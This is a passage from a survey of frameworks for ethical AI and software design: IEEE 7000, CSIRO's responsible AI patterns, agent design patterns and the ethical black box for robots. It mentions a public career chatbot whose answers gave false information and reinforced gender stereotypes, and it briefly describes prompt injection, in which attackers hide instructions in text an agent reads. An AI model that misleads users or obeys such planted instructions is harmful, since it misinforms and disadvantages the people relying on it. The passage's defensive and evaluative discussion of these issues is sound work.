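The transparency process runs alongside all the other steps and maintains the register, which records who took part and where they disagreed. Executives sign the ranking, and engineers sign for the risks they accept. Spiekermann and Winkler cite Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build the software used to cheat on emissions tests. They also expect signatures to change behaviour, arguing that a team should probably reconsider a decision that nobody will sign.

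A register can prove only that a company made an effort. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest measuring a company's "ethical maturity" by how many core values it has addressed in the design, but a company could address all fourteen and still run a harmful service. The standard states that it cannot guarantee an ethical system, because much depends on the people who apply it.

The start-up's chief executive received the results a year into the project and did not want to hear that the service might create distrust among doctors. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which eventually declined to cooperate, and he gave up on ranking doctors. The exercise had identified the most important problem, that the service would work only with lasting support from the medical profession, but it came too late to change a plan that was already fixed. Spiekermann and Winkler now recommend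 starting such exercises in the earliest phase of a product.

### Do the ethical questions find more?

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the three questions with product roadmapping, a common way of planning which features a product will get and when. They recruited 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, mostly in teams, on the telemedicine service. After about six hours of lectures, the students drew up a roadmap based on new technology, competitors and users' needs. They then had six hours of teaching on the ethical theories and analysed the same product again with the three questions, labelling each idea with the value behind it.

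Students came up with more than three times as many value ideas using the ethical questions as they did using the roadmap. These ideas covered more kinds of value, including more that were rare, such as human contact. With the ethical questions, students also anticipated more harms, and to a wider range of people.

The researchers counted an idea only the first time a student had it. Privacy, for example, counted for the roadmap if a student had already mentioned it there. This rule lowered the count for the ethical questions, so the real gap may be even larger. But other features of the design favoured the ethical questions. Every student did the roadmap first, so they already knew the product when they began the ethical analysis. The ethical analysis also had three exercises instead of one, and it told students to look for harms and values, which the roadmap did not. The study is good evidence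 that a team will miss many values if it only plans features. It does not show that moral philosophy made the difference, because asking "who could this hurt?" three times might have worked as well. A group given that question for the same length of time would have been a better comparison.

The same caution applies to Spiekermann and Winkler's claim, which cites an earlier working paper by Bednar and Spiekermann, that the method detects ten times as many harms as ordinary development. A roadmap is a plan for pleasing customers, so it would probably list few harms.

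People who identify a harm may also fail to act on it. *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023) reports that participants stayed optimistic about the product and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written themselves. The start-up's chief executive reacted similarly. This is a more serious problem for the method than a shortage of ideas, and it suggests that the signatures and the option of cancelling the product matter more than the length of the list.

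Winkler (2023), *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, a doctoral thesis by a member of the working group, includes an experiment on a smaller part of the method, namely whether simply asking people for values helps. Winkler asked 293 people, most of them students, what a navigation app should never forget. The question was worded differently for each group, in terms of goals, needs, values in the everyday sense, values in Scheler's sense or plain user requirements. The group given Scheler's definition produced fewer functional requirements than the group asked about goals (2.23 per person against 3.44). The group asked about everyday values wrote slightly more original non-functional requirements, which concern qualities such as reliability, than the group asked for user requirements.

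Another 162 people then rated how each requirement would affect five kinds of sustainability, which Winkler used as a measure of ethical potential. The only statistically significant difference was in economic sustainability, where requirements from the everyday-values group scored lower (5.61 out of 7) than user requirements (5.75). Winkler calls the results inconclusive. Participants spent under five minutes on average and never saw the three ethical questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about IEEE 7000 as a whole. It does suggest that replacing the word "goals" with "values" in a template is not enough to get the benefit.

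### What the process costs, and lighter versions

IEEE 7000 takes a lot of work. An organisation has to involve outside critics, give engineers time for analysis, keep the register up to date and perhaps give up suppliers who will not let it inspect their systems. After a case study with the UNICEF platform Yoma, Yoma's chief technology officer told Spiekermann and Winkler that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system. He said he would definitely use it again because it served stakeholders instead of the founder's ideas. This is encouraging, but it is one manager's opinion, given in an interview with the method's lead author.

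Staffing is another obstacle. Besides the value lead, the standard describes six supporting roles, such as a risk lead and a transparency manager, but the telemedicine start-up had a budget for five people in total. The value lead needs to know engineering, management and ethics and be good with people, and Winkler found it unclear where a company would find or train such a person. Winkler also considers the role dangerously powerful. The value lead helps to identify and rank the values, negotiate compromises and write the record, so one person's blind spot could affect the whole project. Splitting the job, for example by having somebody else keep the register, would reduce that risk but cost more.

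The case studies are few, and most come from Spiekermann's own institute. Winkler points out that nobody has tested any method of this kind by building the same software twice in parallel, with and without the method, and comparing the results. Such a trial would be expensive and hard to control. So far, the evidence covers the ideas and requirements that teams produce, but not the effects of finished systems on people.

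Many software teams also use agile methods, building in short cycles and changing their plans as they go, which fits badly with long preparation and thorough documentation. Spiekermann replies that only critical values need the full risk analysis. For a value such as compassion in a voice assistant, a team can build a prototype in the usual way, show it to stakeholders and improve it, using the ethical value requirements as a guide. This reduces the work in the later stages, but the team still has to elicit and rank values first. According to the standard, it is compatible with agile methods, but in 2023 Winkler knew of no published suggestion for combining them.

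The Eastern Switzerland University of Applied Sciences offers two approaches for such teams. One is Ethical Software Engineering, a collection of practices that add questions about values to documents an agile team already writes. Most agile teams write user stories, which are one-sentence requirements such as "As a patient, I want to see a doctor by video so that I can get a sick note without travelling." One practice, story valuation, extends the sentence with the values the feature promotes and those it harms. The telemedicine story might continue, "and that access to care is promoted, accepting that honesty between patient and doctor is reduced."

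Story valuation takes a team perhaps a few minutes per feature and puts the harm next to the benefit, where the person who approves the feature will see it. The word "accepting" is useful because it presents the harm as somebody's decision. But the practice covers only one feature at a time. The most serious problem in the telemedicine case, rivalry among doctors, came from the business idea as a whole, and a team could have valued every story without noticing it. The team may also guess the values without talking to a patient or a doctor.

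The other approach, Value-Driven Analysis and Design (2024), is closer to the full process. It has seven steps and covers stakeholders and their values before the team commits to features, so it is more likely to catch a problem with the business idea. It borrows from domain-driven design, in which developers model a system in the vocabulary of the people who work in that field, so a doctor could read the team's model of a referral and object to it. A small team could reasonably use the seven steps once at the start of a product and story valuation after that. It could keep IEEE 7000's formal risk analysis for requirements where a failure could injure someone.

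### Use since 2025

The most substantial recent application of the standard is to a career adviser built on ChatGPT, which a large European public employment service launched in early 2024. Users soon complained of false information and biased answers. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), including Spiekermann, used the standard's concepts to find out what had gone wrong. From the logs of all 16,908 sessions in February and March 2024, they screened the 1,863 most relevant conversations and closely analysed 187 that were ethically sensitive, which contained 593 replies from the chatbot.

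They found nine core values and 32 ways in which replies undermined them. Incorrect information, for example, undermined truthfulness. The chatbot's career suggestions support Spiekermann's original argument. It technically avoided discrimination by offering users a range of careers, but its recommendations subtly reinforced gender stereotypes. A team checking "fairness" off a list might well have passed it. However, truthfulness is a well-known value, and a decent list would have included it.

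Motnikar and colleagues selected conversations that were likely to contain problems, so their figures do not show how often the chatbot failed. The researchers, not the users, judged which replies were harmful. They divided the conversations among themselves and discussed doubtful cases, but did not measure how often they agreed. Most importantly, they applied only the part of the method that identifies values, and did so after the launch, so the study does not show a company building an AI system with IEEE 7000 from the beginning. It is a good model for monitoring, because it shows that real conversations can reveal what people in a planning workshop would have to guess.

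Outside Vienna, researchers treat the standard as established but incomplete. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022, which should make it easier for companies to recognise. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) compares it with other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and classes it as voluntary and centred on developers. The paper rates its coverage of data and training as full, but its coverage of deployment and monitoring as partial. Spiekermann and Winkler do want companies to keep collecting feedback after launch and to add new harms to the register, but companies have little reason to pay for this unless a regulator or customer insists. None of these works reports how many organisations use the standard.

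The step from abstract values to concrete requirements is still the least studied. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) reports that this step remains challenging and that a recent systematic review found only two studies that considered it. IEEE 7000 gives a team a procedure for the step and a place to record the result, but no set of tried controls. The telemedicine team had to come up with the idea of hiding the insurance status on its own, and another team with the same problem would have to do the same unless someone had written up the solution as a pattern.

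## The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

Australia's CSIRO publishes solutions of this kind in its Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue. The catalogue has more than fifty patterns, ranging from a switch that turns off a system's AI to a certificate for a whole company. Qinghua Lu and colleagues at Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm, began by asking the agency's own staff what they did about ethics principles.

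### Interviews with 21 scientists and engineers

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 people between February and April 2021. Ten worked in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water, and more than half led a team or group. Each received a summary of Australia's eight AI ethics principles beforehand. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by principle:

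| Principle | Interviews in which it came up (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

Reliability, safety and security are familiar engineering goals with established methods. There are far fewer established methods for human-centred values, which in the Australian text means respect for human rights, diversity and personal autonomy. But the counts cover what people talked about, which may differ from what they did. Someone who forecasts crop yields may never build anything that the public would want to contest.

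The most important finding for the catalogue was that teams either left ethical aims out of their requirements or wrote them as broad objectives with no verifiable result. One interviewee described a project that used machine learning to forecast the yield of a grass species. Its objective included an environmental benefit from the start, but an objective like that is too broad to test.

Other practices were informal too. Teams tended to assess ethical risk only once, even when a model would keep learning after release. One team checked its data by hand to make sure no frame contained a person. When principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other.

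Lu and colleagues believe that their findings apply to most AI teams, but that seems too broad. Most of the interviewees worked on research projects and concentrated on the model, so they had less reason than a bank's developers to think about appeals or regulators. The interviews are better evidence that even people at CSIRO seldom turned Australia's principles into requirements. CSIRO had done the research that led to those principles, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI at Scale*, an article by Lu's group.

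### A template that rated relevance

The same 2021 paper introduced a template for patterns. The template has the usual fields, such as benefits, drawbacks and known uses, and adds who should use the pattern, whom it affects and at which stage of development it applies. It also distinguishes making a system more trustworthy, meaning that the system better meets the principles, from giving people evidence to trust it. Interviewees had often mixed up these two objectives.

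The most unusual field rates the pattern's relevance to each of the eight principles as high, medium, low or not applicable. The AI mode switcher, which lets people turn a system's AI on and off, is rated high for reliability and safety and for human-centred values, medium for wellbeing, and not applicable for privacy or fairness. An engineer with a fairness problem could therefore skip it and look for a pattern rated higher for fairness.

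The ratings aren't dependable enough to be a useful index, because Lu and colleagues published no criteria for telling high from medium and soon dropped the scale. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses only "yes" and "N/A", and applies them to seven principles from a Harvard study instead of Australia's eight. At least four of its 14 patterns have a "yes" for all seven principles, so the ratings don't help anyone choose between them.

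The online catalogue now simply lists the relevant principles for each pattern. For the mode switcher, these are human-centred values, contestability, and privacy and security. Privacy was previously marked not applicable, and reliability and safety, previously rated high, is no longer listed. Either view is defensible, since disconnecting a misbehaving system from the internet could protect both safety and privacy. But CSIRO doesn't explain the change, so engineers should treat the list as a hint about where to look and make their own judgement.

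### How the group built the catalogue

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) based the full catalogue, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, on a review of academic papers and "grey" literature, meaning material from companies, governments and other organisations. They used words from Australia's eight principles as search terms, covered material up to 31 July 2022, and kept 205 academic items and 69 grey ones. They counted each company once, so Microsoft's 13 tools for responsible AI count as one item.

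The group included only work that offered a solution or a tool, and excluded work that covered only high-level principles or only algorithms. When they found a reusable solution, they named it and filled in the template. For example, several papers addressed privacy through federated learning, which trains a model on many devices without collecting the data in one place. This became the "federated learner" pattern. The known uses came from both the review and a separate manual search.

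The patterns fall into three groups:

- **Governance patterns** (24) are for regulators, managers and teams. They include a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out a product under relaxed rules, an ethics committee, and a contract that sets out who is accountable for what.
- **Process patterns** (17) are for stages of development, from requirements to operation. They include ethical user stories, acceptance tests for ethical requirements, and releasing a system to a small group of users first.
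- **Product patterns** (14) are features to build into the system or the tools around it.

A February 2023 version contained 63 patterns because it had 22 product patterns, including narrower techniques for measuring fairness, explaining models and protecting data.

One process pattern, the verifiable ethical requirement, addresses the problem that the interviews exposed. Every ethical requirement must have acceptance criteria that a person or machine can check later. If nobody can determine whether the system meets a requirement, the team should revise or remove it. This is good discipline, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some principles, such as human-centred values, are hard to test with numbers. A team in a hurry could therefore delete requirements about people's autonomy and keep the ones about uptime. It would be safer to allow removal only after somebody responsible for the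 value has agreed that no better wording exists.

The product patterns are closest to what a software engineer would recognise as design patterns. Lu and colleagues arrange them in layers. The supply chain layer produces the system's components, the system layer is the deployed system, and the operation layer monitors and supports it.

| Layer | Pattern | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Bill of materials registry | Lists every component and its supplier |
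| Supply chain | Verifiable ethical credential | Gives cryptographic proof that a system, company or operator meets a standard |
| Supply chain | Co-versioning registry | Tracks which versions of data, model, code and settings belong together |
| Supply chain | Federated learner | Trains a model on many devices and shares only the model updates |
| System | AI mode switcher | Lets people turn the AI on or off, or override it |
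| System | Multi-model decision maker | Runs different models on one task and combines or compares their answers |
| System | Homogeneous redundancy | Runs identical components and cross-checks them |
| Operation | Continuous ethical validator | Checks the running system against its ethical requirements |
| Operation | Ethical sandbox | Runs an AI component in isolation from the rest of the system |
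| Operation | Ethical knowledge base | Links laws, principles and guidelines to parts of the system |
| Operation | Ethical digital twin | Simulates the system to predict unethical behaviour |
| Operation | Incentive registry | Records rewards for ethical behaviour |
| Operation | Ethical black box | Records what the system did, for later investigation |
| Operation | Global-view auditor | Compares data from several systems after an incident |

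The online edition has replaced "ethical" with "RAI" (responsible AI) in most of these names. They now sound less grand, but "RAI sandbox" is even less informative to a newcomer.

### The AI mode switcher

The entry in CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* shows how the template works:

| Field | Entry, in brief |
|---|---|
| Context | AI systems should support people's capacity to govern themselves |
| Problem | How can users turn the AI component on and off efficiently? |
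| Solution | Build in ways to start, stop and override the AI, so that the user or operator decides when to rely on it |
| Benefits | People trust the system more because they can switch the AI off, and they can override its decisions at any time |
| Drawbacks | Performance then depends heavily on the non-AI components, and frequent switching may disrupt a system that works in real time |
| Known uses | Tesla's Autopilot, whose features drivers can disable or override; Waymo cars with human safety drivers; a Baidu minibus that a staff member can switch to manual driving by braking |

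The team has to choose among several designs for the solution. A kill switch stops the AI immediately. An approval step holds each decision until a person accepts it. A fallback returns the system to its earlier state after a bad decision, and a built-in guard keeps the AI from running outside conditions set in advance. The right choice depends on the harm. A fallback might be enough for a refused loan, because the bank can reverse the decision, but it can't undo a car collision.

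CSIRO lists contestability as a benefit of the switch, but this is only partly true for a bank. Elsewhere, the catalogue distinguishes "AI users", such as loan officers, from "AI impacted subjects", such as loan applicants, and the switch is for the loan officer. The solution includes a channel for complaints, but it is mentioned in only one sentence and takes complaints from end users and operators. A rejected applicant would still need an appeal process, and the pattern doesn't include a design for one.

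One person interviewed in 2021 raised the more basic problem that a drone might not react when its remote pilot flicks the switch, perhaps because the radio link has failed. The entry does not list this failure among the pattern's drawbacks. A team using the pattern should test for it, since people who believe they can stop a system may supervise it less carefully.

### The continuous ethical validator

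An AI system that meets its requirements on release can break them later, because it may encounter data its designers never saw or change as it learns. CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator* pattern adds a component that keeps comparing the system's outcomes with its ethical requirements and sends an alert when a preset condition is met. The team decides how often it runs. The pattern makes maintenance easier because a failed requirement triggers a rebuild of the system, but some ethical risks are hard to measure.

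For the loan system, a team might have the validator compare approval rates each week for men and women with similar incomes and debts, and send an alert if the gap exceeds two percentage points. The pattern supplies the weekly check and the alert, but not the two-point threshold or the decision to compare men with women. Those can come from a framework such as IEEE 7000, as with the call-length threshold in the telemedicine example.

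CSIRO lists all eight Australian principles as relevant to this pattern, but that is doubtful because a validator can monitor reliability closely but can barely monitor human-centred values unless someone finds a measurement that represents them. Teams should choose measurements carefully, because a validator that reports no problems may be measuring the wrong thing.

The known uses are Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, the monitoring product Qualdo, Microsoft's Azure Monitor and OpenAI's work on ChatGPT. Only the Amazon example clearly involves an ethical measure, because it monitors a running model for growing bias. Qualdo tracks data quality and changes in the model, and Azure Monitor is a general service for monitoring software. OpenAI's example mixes monitoring with other safeguards, such as tests before release and a ban on using ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions. CSIRO defines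 an outcome as the consequence of a decision, including whether the system provides the intended benefit. Measuring that for a loan would mean finding out what happened to the applicant, which is much harder than monitoring the model's output.

### The bill of materials registry

Companies often assemble AI systems from parts that other people made, so a bank may not know whose data trained the model inside its loan software. CSIRO's *RAI Bill of Materials Registry* addresses this with a machine-readable list of every component, AI or otherwise. Each record contains the component's name, version and supplier, the other components it depends on, the record's author and a timestamp. Teams can attach a model card, which describes a model and its evaluation, or a datasheet, which does the same for a data set. CSIRO recommends storing the records where nobody can alter them. It suggests a blockchain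 for makers of driverless cars, although that seems more than a bank would need.

The list shows where components come from, clarifies who is responsible for them, and lets people check whether anyone has tampered with them. Its main drawback is the work of keeping it up to date, which grows with the system's complexity.

This pattern supplies the format that the IEEE's advice on recording components lacks. The CSIRO entry specifies which fields to store and offers a choice of two existing standards for exchanging component lists, SPDX and CycloneDX. Each record also names a supplier, which the register in Ethically Aligned Design does not. If a supplier withdraws a faulty data set, the bank can find every system that used it.

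The other known uses are Dependency-Track, which finds known security flaws in components; OpenBOM, which manages parts lists for manufacturers; and Codenotary, which provides bills of materials for software. These tools show that the solution is practical and that people already pay for it. But they come from security and manufacturing, and a complete list of parts will not show whether a loan model is fair. The pattern is still worth using because tracing components is valuable in itself.

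### What a known use can prove

Known uses are supposed to show that a solution works in practice, but many in the catalogue show only that somebody can build it. For the multi-model decision maker, Lu and colleagues cite scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library that can combine several models into an ensemble. An ensemble often predicts better than any one of its models, but that is evidence of performance, not fairness. A bank could train five models on the same biased lending records, combine them and still treat applicants unfairly, perhaps with more confidence because the models agreed.

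Homogeneous redundancy duplicates a component so that a system can cope when one copy fails, as Waymo does with braking and steering. Lu and colleagues extend the idea to AI components that might make unethical decisions. But redundancy only protects against faults that affect one copy at a time. Identical loan models will normally give identical answers to the same application, so comparing their answers would not reveal a bias they all learned in training.

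Some other entries are proposals with little record of repeated use:

- The incentive registry is meant to reward AI systems and the people around them for ethical behaviour. Its known uses are a scheme about academics' careers and an experimental tool that rewards honest participants in federated learning. Lu and colleagues themselves find it hard to say what form the rewards should take.
- The ethical knowledge base is meant to connect rules to the parts of a particular system. Its known uses include a list of guidelines and a portal of reports and standards, which a person would still have to read.
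- The global-view auditor has no named product at all in the 2023 paper.

Other entries have much better support. The known uses of the federated learner are TensorFlow Federated and FATE, which developers use to train models without pooling everyone's data, so these products address the pattern's privacy problem. An engineer can judge an entry by checking whether the cited product had the ethical problem and whether anybody measured that problem before and after the pattern was applied. None of the 14 product entries in the 2023 paper reports such a measurement.

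In the group's own trial, *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023) applied the patterns to a bank chatbot built on IBM's Watson Assistant. The paper has co-authors from the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian. It divides development into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and matches patterns to the risks at each. At the planning stage, for example, an Indigenous customer's wish for answers in both English and an Indigenous language becomes an ethical user story. The team then rewrites the story as a requirement that every response must come with a choice of languages, including an Indigenous one, so that a tester can check it.

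The patterns work well together in that example. The study shows that people who know the catalogue can find a pattern for most risks, but it does not compare a chatbot built with the patterns to one built without them, or report whether customers fared better. It also added two patterns, one of which was k-fold cross-validation, a standard way to test a model by repeatedly holding back part of the data. If ordinary good practice like this counts as a responsible AI pattern, the catalogue can grow without adding much about ethics.

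### The case for patterns

Lu and colleagues argue that engineers would be worse off without patterns. Principles alone give them little beyond "truisms", and checklists and question lists mostly prompt them to invent their own solutions. A pattern gives them a solution to start from and describes its drawbacks. Even a weakly tested pattern can keep a team from overlooking an option, provided that the team doesn't take its inclusion in the catalogue as proof that it works.

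The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue argues that research has concentrated on the model alone and on principles that can be expressed mathematically, such as privacy and fairness. Its survey of tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon supports this. Most of the tools deal with explaining models, privacy, fairness, security or reliability, and very few deal with contestability. Harm can also come from the software around a model, as when a loan officer's screen has no way to record an objection, and patterns for the whole system can address this.

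Patterns at different levels can also support each other. *Operationalizing Responsible AI at Scale* uses facial recognition as an example. A regulator lets companies try out the technology in a sandbox, on strict conditions. A company that buys it keeps a bill of materials, its developers check the supplier's claims about the product, and the supplier gives access only to approved users. The regulator, manager and programmer have different tasks, and the links between the patterns show how those tasks fit together. The article presents this partly as a remedy for poor communication, since engineers and managers often struggle to explain ethical risks to each other.

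These are good reasons to have a catalogue, but they do not resolve the objection about known uses. According to the article, industry partners have adopted some of the patterns in their policies and development guidelines, which is evidence that companies find them usable but not that their systems improved. In 2023, Lu and colleagues were still planning to test the catalogue's usefulness and effectiveness in industrial projects. Until someone does, it is fairest to treat the catalogue as a list of design options, some of them well established.

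### Patterns for machine-learning pipelines

Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh (2023), in *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines*, reused many of CSIRO's patterns and arranged them by the steps of building and running a model, from data collection to monitoring. They argued that the earlier collection did not cover every ethical principle or provide end-to-end monitoring. Their additions include automated ethics testing, "ethics patching" (fixing an ethical fault after release, as one would a security flaw) and ethical drift detection (checking whether a model is gradually departing from its original standards).

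The fullest example is a pattern for reducing bias. The team trains the model on representative data, audits the data, corrects imbalances, and then measures fairness, for instance by comparing how often each group gets a favourable decision. According to the entry, greater fairness may reduce accuracy. The pattern is more specific than most of CSIRO's product patterns, but the team still has to choose a fairness measure.

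Some of the borrowed patterns changed meaning. In CSIRO's catalogue, the AI mode switcher lets people control whether the AI runs. Al Harbi and colleagues describe it as a choice between modes "such as ethical or performance". That could turn a safeguard into a way to switch ethics off. For example, a bank under pressure to approve more loans could choose the performance mode. The change also weakens one of the main benefits of patterns, that engineers who use the same name mean the same thing.

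Al Harbi and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe their patterns as validated by a survey of experts. They recruited participants through LinkedIn and mostly asked how organisations manage data, privacy and security. The results are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests about eight respondents, and the researchers acknowledge that the number was small. One respondent reported using CSIRO's catalogue to identify risks, but CSIRO was among the participating organisations.

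### From ethics principles to agents

CSIRO has since separated finding ethical problems from solving them. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) turns principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability into questions for assessing a system's risks. Lu's group planned for the answers to lead to suitable patterns. This seems a better use of principles than the old relevance ratings, because principles help more with spotting problems than with choosing components. The online catalogue is also mapped to the EU's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in organisations, so a company can start from a legal duty instead of a principle.

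The group made a separate collection for AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) describes each pattern's context, benefits, known uses and effects on software qualities. The group no longer organises the entries by ethics principles, although some of the same concerns remain. For example, an agent's reasoning is easier to explain when it can ask people or other agents for feedback, and different ways for agents to cooperate involve different arrangements for accountability. Engineers can find these patterns useful without having read any ethics principles, but the way the catalogue is organised would not prompt them to ask about fairness.

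*Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes six patterns from 2025 that protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The patterns limit what the agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part that controls its actions. They serve security, a long-standing engineering goal, and start from a specific attack rather than an ethics principle.

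Dao and colleagues propose 12 patterns of their own. They divide an agent into five subsystems, such as perception, reasoning and action, and look for solutions to the problems that arise between them. They criticise CSIRO's agent catalogue for collecting existing features without a theory of why the parts interact as they do, and for offering broad architectural choices where programmers need reusable structures. The criticism is reasonable, but a theory of how agents work does not show that a pattern helps, and Dao and colleagues support their patterns with a qualitative analysis of ReAct, an existing agent design. They count ethical choices among the problems agents face, and one pattern, the Controller, is for ethical oversight. A team that adopts it must still decide which principles the Controller should enforce.

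## The ethical black box: one pattern from principle to device

An ethical black box is a recorder that stores what a robot sensed, decided and did, so that investigators can work out why something went wrong. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, proposed it in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), modelling it on the aircraft flight recorder. CSIRO's catalogue lists it as a product pattern. It is a good pattern to trace because people have worked on every step from the principle to a device that volunteers have tried out in staged accidents.

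The ethical black box applies the principles of transparency and accountability. Winfield and Jirotka argue that a record of a robot's sensor readings and internal state is critical to discovering how and why the robot caused an accident, and therefore to establishing who is responsible. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to use social robots (robots that interact with people) without one. The device makes no moral judgements itself. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) included logging a robot's "ethical governor", the component that does its ethical reasoning, but the later specification has only a general field for decisions.

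### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The standard IEEE 7001 turns transparency into features that an assessor can look for. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which distinguishes five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. These are the levels for two of the groups, in a shortened version for robots:

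| Level | For accident investigators | For users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | A log holds time-stamped sensor readings, user commands and movements | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" |
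| 4 | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" |
| 5 | The designers supply tools for visualising the log | Not defined |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it. Level 4 is the most important step because it adds a record of why the system acted as it did. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes accidents with driverless cars whose simple recorders showed what went wrong but not why. Level 4 is hard to reach because the log needs data from inside the control software that manufacturers don't normally expose. If a neural network makes the decision, there may be no readable reason to log.

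The IEEE says the standard also covers software without a body, such as chatbots and medical advice systems, so a bank could apply it to loan software. A log of the reasons for each decision would help explain a particular refusal, which the register in *Ethically Aligned Design* could not do.

IEEE 7001 does not specify which level a product needs. Winfield and Booth's group recommend choosing it based on an ethical risk assessment, and give the example of a fictional company that makes cleaning robots for hospitals. The company chooses level 3 for investigators and explains that it doesn't need levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording the reason for stopping at a level is a good habit because it gives reviewers a chance to disagree with it.

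However, a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual and no log would pass. Winfield and colleagues accept that "compliant with P7001" would be misleading on its own, and want companies to report the level for every group.

### What the recorder stores

Level 3 requires a standard format for robot logs, which did not exist in 2021. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a first draft of one in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The paper also presents the recorder as a way for robots to answer users' "why" questions, but acknowledges in a footnote that a robot would have to read its own log to do so, which breaks the one-way rule.

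The recorder keeps one record about the robot, one about the log itself, and as many records of the robot's operation as fit in its memory. The record about the robot must include the manufacturer and the name and contact details of a responsible person.

The operational records can contain motor positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound clips, camera images, commands and the robot's replies. For each decision, the recorder stores a numeric code and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected". The suggested schedule is to record motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever they occur. A person can fall in less than two seconds, so a robot that lifts or steadies people would probably need to record more often.

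Nearly all of this is optional. The only compulsory parts of an operational record are administrative data, such as the time, the record's size and a checksum. A manufacturer could follow the format exactly without ever logging a decision. Level 3 of the IEEE standard requires decisions in the log, so the two documents work better together.

The draft sets no retention period. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest record, so its memory size determines how far back an investigator can look. The draft's sample camera image is 307,200 bytes. At one image every ten seconds, a single camera would produce about 2.7 gigabytes a day, and a 64-gigabyte card would hold at most 24 days of images. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event recorder as little as 30 seconds.

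Security needs more work too. The draft defines the recorder as a system for "securely" recording data, but specifies a non-cryptographic checksum. This catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. An investigator who suspects the manufacturer would want stronger protection, such as a digital signature. Winfield (2022) acknowledges in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that the draft is incomplete and covers only the data and its format.

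### A fall in a retirement flat

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, set out to test the recorder by staging three accidents with real robots and having people investigate them. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) first worked through an imaginary case. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor. The robot should have called for help, but a paramedic sees it wandering around the flat instead.

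The investigators in the story interview everyone, read the log, and draw a "why-because" graph, which links each event to its causes by asking whether it would still have happened without them. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub and that its camera and navigation data were faulty. It doesn't show why the data were faulty, but the likely explanation comes from the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week on the retirement complex's instructions. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm, and they recommend a backup connection.

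The team invented both the accident and the findings, so this case only illustrates the method. During the pandemic, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021, *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*) tried out part of the method online by asking people to imagine coming upon the accident and then give testimony.

A pilot with a real robot followed in April 2022. Five men from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the resident (now Ross), the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager, alongside a humanoid robot called Pepper. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plot. Two researchers from Oxford, who knew nothing about the plot, inspected the scene, read the log and questioned the five witnesses. Winfield reports that the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident, but he withheld the details because the team planned to repeat the exercise.

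The repeat took place that July with five volunteers and two new investigators, one an expert on accidents and the other on robot safety. The investigators were also right, according to the project's news page, RoboTIPS (2025). Neither account distinguishes the conclusions based on the log from those based on the witnesses, so it is hard to judge how much the recorder contributed.

The second scenario, in June 2023, was about psychological harm. A girl had become attached to a robotic dog, and the attachment began to cause her stress, partly because a software virus changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team simulated only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The investigators used both testimony and the log to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

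### The exoskeleton accident

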